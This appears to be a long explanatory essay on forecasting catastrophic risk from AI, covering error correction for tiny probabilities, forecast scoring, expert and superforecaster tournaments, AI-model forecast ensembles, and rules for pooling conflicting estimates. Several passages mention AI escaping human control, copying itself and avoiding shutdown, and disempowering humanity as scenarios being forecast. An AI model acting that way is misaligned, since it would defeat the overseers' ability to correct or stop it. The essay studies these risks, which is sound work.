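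Later writers often give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 news report on a paper by Tegmark and three students, uses this smaller figure. Tegmark and the students urge AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI will escape human control. The term refers to a calculation that probably never took place. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark himself puts the probability of escape at 90%.

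Bethe's "impossible" refers to P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Before the first test, someone who trusted his physics still had to allow for a mistake in it. The theory was solid, and overestimating the fusion rate protected the result against one known gap in the data. The model was weaker. Konopinski and his coauthors admitted that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had considered, and asked for further work. The Castle Bravo test later showed that weapon designers at Los Alamos, the same laboratory, could leave an important reaction out of a model.

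### Very high and middling estimates

In these cases the correction raises the risk, because a figure near zero has almost no room to fall. It lowers a figure near 100% for the same reason. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe. Someone who is 70% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it is not, should conclude that the chance is

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68%.

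Their chance of escaping catastrophe rises from 5% to 32%. With the same two judgments, other arguments would give these results:

| Risk implied by the argument | Risk after the correction |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 36.5% |
| 95% | 68% |

The corrected estimate is a weighted average of the argument's estimate and 5%. The 10% estimate hardly moves because it is already close to 5%, while the 0.01% estimate rises 150-fold. Collider physicists therefore have to worry much more about hidden errors than someone whose argument implies a 10% risk from AI.

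David Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.00002%. A reader might allow a 1% chance that reasoning of this kind is badly wrong, and put the risk at 5% in that case. The reader's overall estimate would then be 0.05%, about 2,500 times Thorstad's figure.

Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99%. That number is hard to support even with an argument that makes doom certain. Someone who gave doom a 50% chance if the argument failed would have to be 98% sure of the argument to reach 99%. Yampolskiy's figure may already include his doubts about his own reasoning, however, and correcting it for possible error would then count them twice. The correction is meant for the probability an argument produces, because a person's considered credence should already allow for error.

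### How much weight the correction can bear

P(X|not A) is itself a guess, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest part to estimate. But a reader who takes a reported risk of one in a billion at face value is also guessing. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, even a one-in-a-million risk if it is flawed would double the reported figure.

For strangelets, such a low number might be defensible. As Jaffe and colleagues argue, the assumptions that invalidate the evidence from the Moon and stars do not make a disaster more likely. A disaster would still require all four of their conditions to hold. If each has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the risk is one in 100 million, even without the astronomical evidence. Ord and colleagues' one in a thousand would then be far too high if the error were in the astronomical part of the argument. It is easier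 to defend if nuclear theory is wrong, because the four 1% figures depend on that theory too.

Critics also worry that the method could make any far-fetched danger look serious, since nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply helps us decide whether to drop the pencil, but it doesn't establish how probable the disaster is. Combining the probabilities of many such dangers gives a rough check. Someone who gave each of a million independent dangers a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world this year would have to put the chance of surviving the year at 37%. Most of those dangers must therefore be much less likely than one in a million. The method also allows tiny probabilities where there are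 good grounds for them, as there are for a lottery.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should believe the reported probability of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

Careful checking can't rule out every flaw in an argument for safety, but adding more arguments can reduce the risk from undetected flaws. Suppose two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if every argument we relied on were flawed. Flaws then add one in a million to the risk if we rely on one argument, and one in a billion if we rely on both. The improvement could be smaller in practice, because the failure of two arguments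 might make us think the disaster more likely than the failure of one would.

A second argument helps much less if it shares a weakness with the first. If a tenth of the flaws in each argument would also ruin the other, the second argument makes the risk from flaws only ten times smaller, rather than a thousand times smaller. Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about RHIC overlap in this way, because physicists need theory to work out what a strangelet would do to the Moon or a star.

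Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team look for dangers while another assesses the risk objectively. If a theory also predicts smaller and more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with the record of such accidents. Repeating a calculation catches arithmetic errors, but a second team that uses the same model will miss whatever the first team left out of it. Building a new model can expose those omissions, though it will not reveal a mistake in a theory that both teams accept.

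## What forecasters say, and how far they can be checked

New models and independent teams can test an argument, but to test the judgment of the person making it, we can check their past predictions, as we do with weather forecasters. Since 2022, researchers have tried to apply this kind of test to catastrophic risk by collecting forecasts from experts, superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding record on short-range questions) and, most recently, AI systems. Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters.

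### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI systems did it in July 2025, so the two forecasts score

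(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835.

If AI had failed, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.0074. One bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so researchers average scores over many questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report an average of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI model in their sample. Someone who gave 68% to the right answer every time would score about the same.

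The square makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what they report, and the other is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Averages can also show how well calibrated a forecaster is, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events they call 10% likely should happen. Small probabilities take much longer to check. If the events someone calls 1% likely never happen, we would still need about 300 such forecasts to reject the 1% figure at the usual 95% confidence level.

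### Why extinction is different

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a series of events. In 2022, a group of experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, and a group of superforecasters put it at 0.0001%, 200 times lower. If people are still here in 2031, both forecasts will have nearly perfect scores. Someone who started with 50% confidence in each forecast would then have only 50.005% confidence in the superforecasters'.

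Waiting longer does surprisingly little to show which forecast is better. The two forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%. By 2101, most of the forecasters would be dead, and someone who had given the two forecasts even odds of being right would, if humanity had survived, raise the odds on the lower one only to 50.7%.

Nobody can be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast. A scoring rule that encourages honest forecasts about a mathematics contest therefore gives people who care about their score a reason to report a zero chance of extinction, whatever they believe.

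### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The organizers paid prizes for written reasoning that helped other people forecast better. For questions that would resolve after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

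A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together. By 2100, experts expected a catastrophe with a probability of 20% and extinction with 6%, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

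| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and estimates within each group differed by several powers of ten. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low.

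Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would. They suggest that people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more when they didn't risk being proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

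Participants who commented on the results gave more mundane explanations. They had argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not typical of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median of a small group of volunteers with an unusual interest in the subject, and is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers in general think.

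### Percentages or odds

The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times lower.

Few people can have held either figure as a settled belief. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "5%" on a percentage scale and "1 in 30 million" after reading about lightning strikes, because each looks small in its context. The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so we can't tell which mattered more. One commenter proposed asking for odds next to examples of fairly common events, which would separate their effects.

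It is unclear whether experts would shift as much. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but a smaller effect could still be large. A hundredfold drop, though far smaller than the public's, would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.03%.

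### Two groups that could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact between them. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the course of the project, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

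The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so these numbers don't measure how common either view is. They found the worried participants through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The project can help explain why the disagreement lasts.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason for their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Nearly all of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe is about what happens after such AI exists. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the forecasts imply that one would follow with a probability of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the worried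 group.

The worried group and the skeptics differed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included a large fall in population or very low well-being.

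These differences reflected two starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, which the skeptics doubted could predict the future. One commenter suggested that this might have little to do with temperament, since people who expect a break with history have to explain why it will happen and can't just point to the record, as people who expect continuity can.

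Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could, without help, do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, one of the top questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

### The expert panel in 2026

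The institute now surveys a larger and more varied group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

The median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The survey also collected estimates that assumed either slow progress by 2030, with AI only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

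| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those the AI experts gave in 2022. The two studies asked different people, so the difference is not evidence that experts have become less worried. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, but mostly in software and mathematics. The rapid scenario also requires physical skill, so this progress alone doesn't justify replacing the 2% with 5%.

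Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median estimate is far below Hubinger's. He gave a more than 10% chance that every human would die by about 2036, while the median expert gives a 5% chance of a less severe disaster by about 2050.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. A single accident could meet this threshold, and forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A headline saying that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not would be defensible for this event, but it would overstate their probability for the catastrophe in the table by a factor of about 30.

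*New paper*, a summary of a study of 272 AI experts, reports that they judged "catastrophic" outcomes more than 10% likely if business continued as usual. In that study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

### Forecasts by AI models

On September 11, 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The first ensemble consisted of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The dashboard's headline figures, the medians of their answers, were a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2030, a 6% chance by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100.

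The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two, so those two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the forecasts were therefore fairly close, and Opus 5's was much lower.

The ensemble may not be a neutral check on the expert panel's 2% and the higher numbers from AI companies, because two of its four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Models trained on similar text may also share the same mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that each model searches the web for sources before it answers, so those sources may well include the human forecasts that the ensemble would be used to check.

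Published comparisons of forecasts also need checking. The institute's launch post contrasts the panel's 2% with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei, but his figure also covered other outcomes.

The best reason to take the models seriously is their record on ordinary questions. ForecastBench tests forecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and from regularly updated data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

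Good Judgment, a forecasting firm that works with superforecasters and so has an interest in the outcome, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. In the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters add that AI does best where data is plentiful and worse on geopolitics. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that entrants see the market price when they answer a market question. By August, none of the 527 forecasters on the site had clearly beaten that price, so an entrant could do well by copying it.

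In a more recent contest with live opponents, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin so small that chance easily explains it (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals did outscore every individual bot. On ordinary questions, then, choosing between a top AI system and a top human team makes little difference.

A forecast of catastrophe by 2050 concerns an unprecedented event decades away, and much of it depends on how fast AI improves. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI progress is the field where both human and AI forecasters have done unusually badly. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to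 one of them.

### What the tournament got wrong

By late 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. Besides the olympiad question, three questions were about how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

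Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters were among those who had expected the slowest progress, while AI experts did somewhat better. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

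The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may not make their risk estimates more trustworthy than the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, and that the experts did worse. Experts had expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster technical progress in both fields, which would explain both results. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

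The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy over two or three years has not helped us decide whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

The mistakes about AI progress matter for the part of a risk estimate that depends on when powerful AI arrives. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labor) would arrive by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

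Someone who held both superforecaster figures could give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%, because a 22.5% chance of AGI and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives already produce the full 0.225% risk. If AI progress has persuaded that person that AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, they should raise their estimate of extinction to about 1%, which is more than a fourfold increase but still only a tenth of Hubinger's 10%. Reaching 10% would require a different view of what AI would do once it arrived, and an olympiad medal is little evidence about that. The 1% may still be too low for AGI that arrives soon, because it averages over arrivals as late as 2070.

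### Questions with earlier answers

Researchers have tried to get around the long wait by asking about events that would change people's minds. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1%. They think there is a 10% chance of some alarming event by 2030, and say that it would raise their estimate to 5%. To be consistent, they must lower the estimate to about 0.56% if the event does not happen, because

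0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%.

In 2030 we can see whether the event occurred, which tests the forecast, and whether the person revised as promised. The promise commits the person in advance to treating some evidence as important, but we cannot test whether 5% was the right response.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change forecasts of extinction. Eight superforecasters then rated how much they expected each answer to change their own estimate. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the best asked whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year or keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election.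 Even that question was expected to provide only about 3.6% as much information as learning whether extinction happens. With eight raters, the ranking is tentative, but the difficulty is probably general, because few people expect the most informative events to happen soon.

Conditional answers are also easy to misread as claims about cause. The expert panel's risk estimate is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by that factor. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world with weak regulation, and weak regulation would be dangerous for other reasons. Alexander reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. To study the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game,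 change one thing and see what happens.

Smaller harms offer another partial test because they happen more often. The median expert on the 2026 panel thought that if the AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. This implies a probability of roughly 31% by 2035, high enough that whether the event happens in those nine years would be some evidence about the forecast. But a power cut caused by faulty software would count as such an event, and we would learn little from it about whether AI might try to disempower humanity.

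Forecasts of more serious harms are more relevant to catastrophic risk but take longer to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. We can test models for those abilities now. The fivefold increase in risk is much harder to test, because the chance of seeing no such epidemic for ten years is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

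Scoring people against other forecasters removes the need to wait for outcomes. In the tournament's version, called reciprocal scoring, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organizers could score those predictions and pay participants right away. The idea is that people who understand how others see a question may also judge it better. Hadshar cites evidence that high scorers are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

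The forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. For extinction by AI before 2100, the median among the top fifth of superforecasters was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; they were no better at predicting experts. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so the scores may partly measure how familiar they are with one another's views. If everyone shared the same mistaken view of AI, the highest score would go to whoever best predicted that view.

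## Combining uncertain and conflicting estimates

When forecasters disagree, the reader has several estimates for the same event. A single forecaster may also be unsure which estimate to give, especially for one step in a long argument. In both cases, someone has to combine the estimates into one, and the choice of method can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

### When the stages are uncertain

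Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and you think the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. If your uncertainty about one probability is independent of your uncertainty about the other, there are four equally likely cases. The chance of catastrophe is 0.01% in one of them, 0.5% in two and 25% in the last. The mean is 6.5%, but the median is 0.5%.

The two differ because a low probability at one stage is enough to make the product tiny, and a high probability at another can't compensate, since no probability exceeds 100%. Most cases therefore end up low, and the few in which every stage has a high probability account for most of the mean. In this example, the 25% case contributes 6.25 of the 6.5 percentage points.

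Now suppose both stages depend on the same unknown fact, such as how well people handle dangerous technology, so that both are 1% or both are 50%. The mean rises to 12.5%. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y,

where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. In this example it adds 6 percentage points. With six such stages, the mean is about 0.03% if they vary independently and 0.8% if they move together, a 28-fold difference.

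### "Dissolving" the risk from AI

Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's premises. The method came from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, who wanted to know why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. In their simplest example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives an expected 100 inhabited stars among 100 billion, so finding none would be astonishing. Using the full ranges gives the same average, but the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time.

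For AI, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. Assuming that AGI had been invented, they gave probabilities for six stages adapted from Carlsmith's, with no deadline for the catastrophe. The survey covered only AI that escapes human control, so one stage excluded AI that people deliberately use to cause a disaster. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% average when Bates asked for the overall risk directly.

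Bates then had a computer assemble 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each forecast, it picked one person's answer at random for every stage and multiplied the answers together. Bates's best estimate of the risk, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds in these forecasts, a type of average that gives very low figures a lot of influence. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

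That conclusion can be true while the overall risk is much higher. In the earlier example, the revolver is either full or empty, with a one-in-six chance that it is full. The player is most probably in a world where the first shot carries no risk, and the median risk is zero. But the chance of dying is still 17%, and the player should use that number when deciding whether to pull the trigger. In about 5% of Bates's synthetic forecasts, the risk was 50% or more. If the forecasts represent possible worlds, those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which already exceeds 1.6%. The ordinary mean of all 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%.

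The independence assumption lowers even that figure. Mixing answers from different people assumes that someone who is pessimistic about alignment is no more likely than anyone else to be pessimistic about containing a hostile AI. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the mean was 17.3%. The mixing seems to have lowered the estimate by nearly half, much as averaging Garfinkel's and Lifland's figures stage by stage did, though missing answers may explain part of the gap. Bates acknowledged that correlation was a serious weakness of the method, though the correlations in the survey looked modest.

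The 1.6% estimate also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the estimate rose to about 7%. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and cared more about the whole distribution than about any average of it.

The distribution can help identify which research would be valuable. Showing whether a stage's probability is 1% or 50% would matter a lot, because the two call for very different responses. Bates recommended more work on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. Respondents who called themselves experts differed most from the whole group at that stage, giving AI a 76% chance of disempowering humanity, compared with 57%. But we can't learn from a survey how much of the spread in its answers research could resolve. One person may answer 50% because they think the outcome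 depends on decisions nobody has made yet, and another because they think alignment is either easy or nearly impossible but have no idea which. Only the second would expect alignment research to change their estimate much.

### One number from two groups

Skeptics and worried participants discussed AI for eight weeks in 2023 and ended with median probabilities of 0.12% and 20%, respectively. Pooling means combining such figures into one by a stated rule. There are three common ways to average them.

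The arithmetic mean adds the two probabilities and halves the total. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The third rule does the same with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so the pooled odds are

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of 1.7%. Each rule can also pool the two groups' probabilities that there will be no catastrophe, 99.88% and 80%.

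| Rule | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 10% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.5% | 89.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 98.3% |

The geometric mean of probabilities can be ruled out because the probabilities it gives for the event happening and not happening add up to only 91%. For a yes-or-no question, the other two rules give probabilities that add up to 100%, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of six.

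Which rule is right depends on why the groups disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when only one of two alternatives applies and each is equally likely, for example when one group understands the situation, the other adds nothing useful, and we can't tell which is which. The geometric mean of odds is correct in some narrower cases. One is when both groups are repeating the same evidence, but then they should report roughly the same number, and these two estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. Another is when each group has separate evidence but has exaggerated it, in effect counting it twice.

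If two people start from the same probability and then each find independent evidence, the correct way to combine their estimates is to multiply their odds and divide by the odds they started from, rather than to take any kind of average. Applied to the skeptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%, this gives 2.9% if both groups started at 1%. If they started at 0.1%, it gives 23%, higher than either group's estimate, because the skeptics' evidence barely changed their view while the worried group's evidence raised its estimate a lot. If they started at 50%, it gives 0.03%, lower than either. The two groups had read much of the same material and argued over it for weeks, so their evidence was far from independent. But the example shows that even a correct rule requires the starting probability as well as the two final estimates.

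### The case for each average

*Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) defends the arithmetic mean, partly because averaging log odds gives inconsistent results when there are more than two outcomes. Averaging log odds, the logarithms of the odds, is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives a different one 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third, but averaging log odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the three probabilities fixes the total, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether the other two are listed separately or combined.

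This matters for AI because people often divide the future into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither. Someone who pools the odds for each outcome separately can't simply add the results for extinction and disempowerment to get the probability of an existential catastrophe.

The odds rule is also much more sensitive to extreme figures. If the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%. Supporters of the odds rule consider this an advantage, since someone who gives a tiny probability may have a good reason for it. In a simulation that a reader posted in reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, forecasters saw the same evidence arrive over time but reported at different points. Those who reported later had seen more of it and tended to give more extreme probabilities,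 so averaging log odds worked better than averaging probabilities.

Tiny probabilities can also come from knowing nothing. Someone with no special information gives any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses about a one-in-a-million chance. If another person gives one sequence 10%, that person is the one claiming to know something. The dispute about AI could be like either example. The skeptics may be confident for good reasons that the worried group has missed, or they may only be assuming that the world will go on much as before.

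Another argument for the odds rule is that it gives the same answer whether we pool estimates before or after updating on new evidence, provided the groups agree on how strong that evidence is. Suppose both groups agree that a piece of news is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The arithmetic mean gives 36% if we pool before updating on the news and 28% if we pool afterward. The answers differ because pooling afterward keeps the two groups' weights equal, even though the worried group had thought the news more likely. If we instead weight each group in proportion to the probability it gave the news, both orders give 36%.

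*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the arithmetic mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual forecasters' scores. If the catastrophe happened, the two groups' scores would average 0.819, while the arithmetic mean would score 0.809 and the geometric mean of odds would score 0.966 (lower is better). The arithmetic mean can still score worse than the best forecaster.

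### What works on ordinary questions

Evidence from questions with known answers mostly favors the odds rule. In a 2014 study led by Ville Satopää, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the rule beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Pushing the pooled figure away from 50%, a step called extremizing, improved the results further. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also favors averaging log odds in practice, despite the proof. If four runs of an AI forecaster give 95% and one malfunctions and returns 50%, the arithmetic mean is 86%, while the odds rule gives 91%.

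The advantage of using the geometric mean of odds can be small. SimonM, who also argued for log odds in a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, compared ways of combining forecasts on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, so giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than changing the averaging method did.

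The odds rule's advantage may also come partly from forecasters being too cautious, since it usually gives a figure further from 50% than the arithmetic mean does. Nobody knows whether people who estimate the risk of extinction are too cautious or too extreme. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns weights for AI forecasters from past forecasts instead of fixing them in advance, but there are no past human extinctions from which to learn weights for extinction forecasts.

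For the two groups in the 2023 project, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend. They disagreed mainly about which broad picture of the world to start from, so it makes more sense to treat their figures as rival views than as two noisy readings of the same quantity. Equal weights are harder to justify, because the organizers chose the groups for their disagreement, which doesn't suggest that each is equally likely to be right. A reader who gives the skeptics 80% of the weight gets 4.1%, and one who gives them 95% gets 1.1%, though most of each average still comes from the worried group's figure.

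The 10% should always appear with the 0.12% and the 20%. Hardly anyone in either group would call 10% their own view, and giving it alone hides the disagreement, which the reader most needs to know about. Estimates of 9% and 11% also average 10%, but for them the odds rule gives almost the same answer. Showing the spread lets the reader see how much the result depends on the rule.

### What "1% to 40%" can mean

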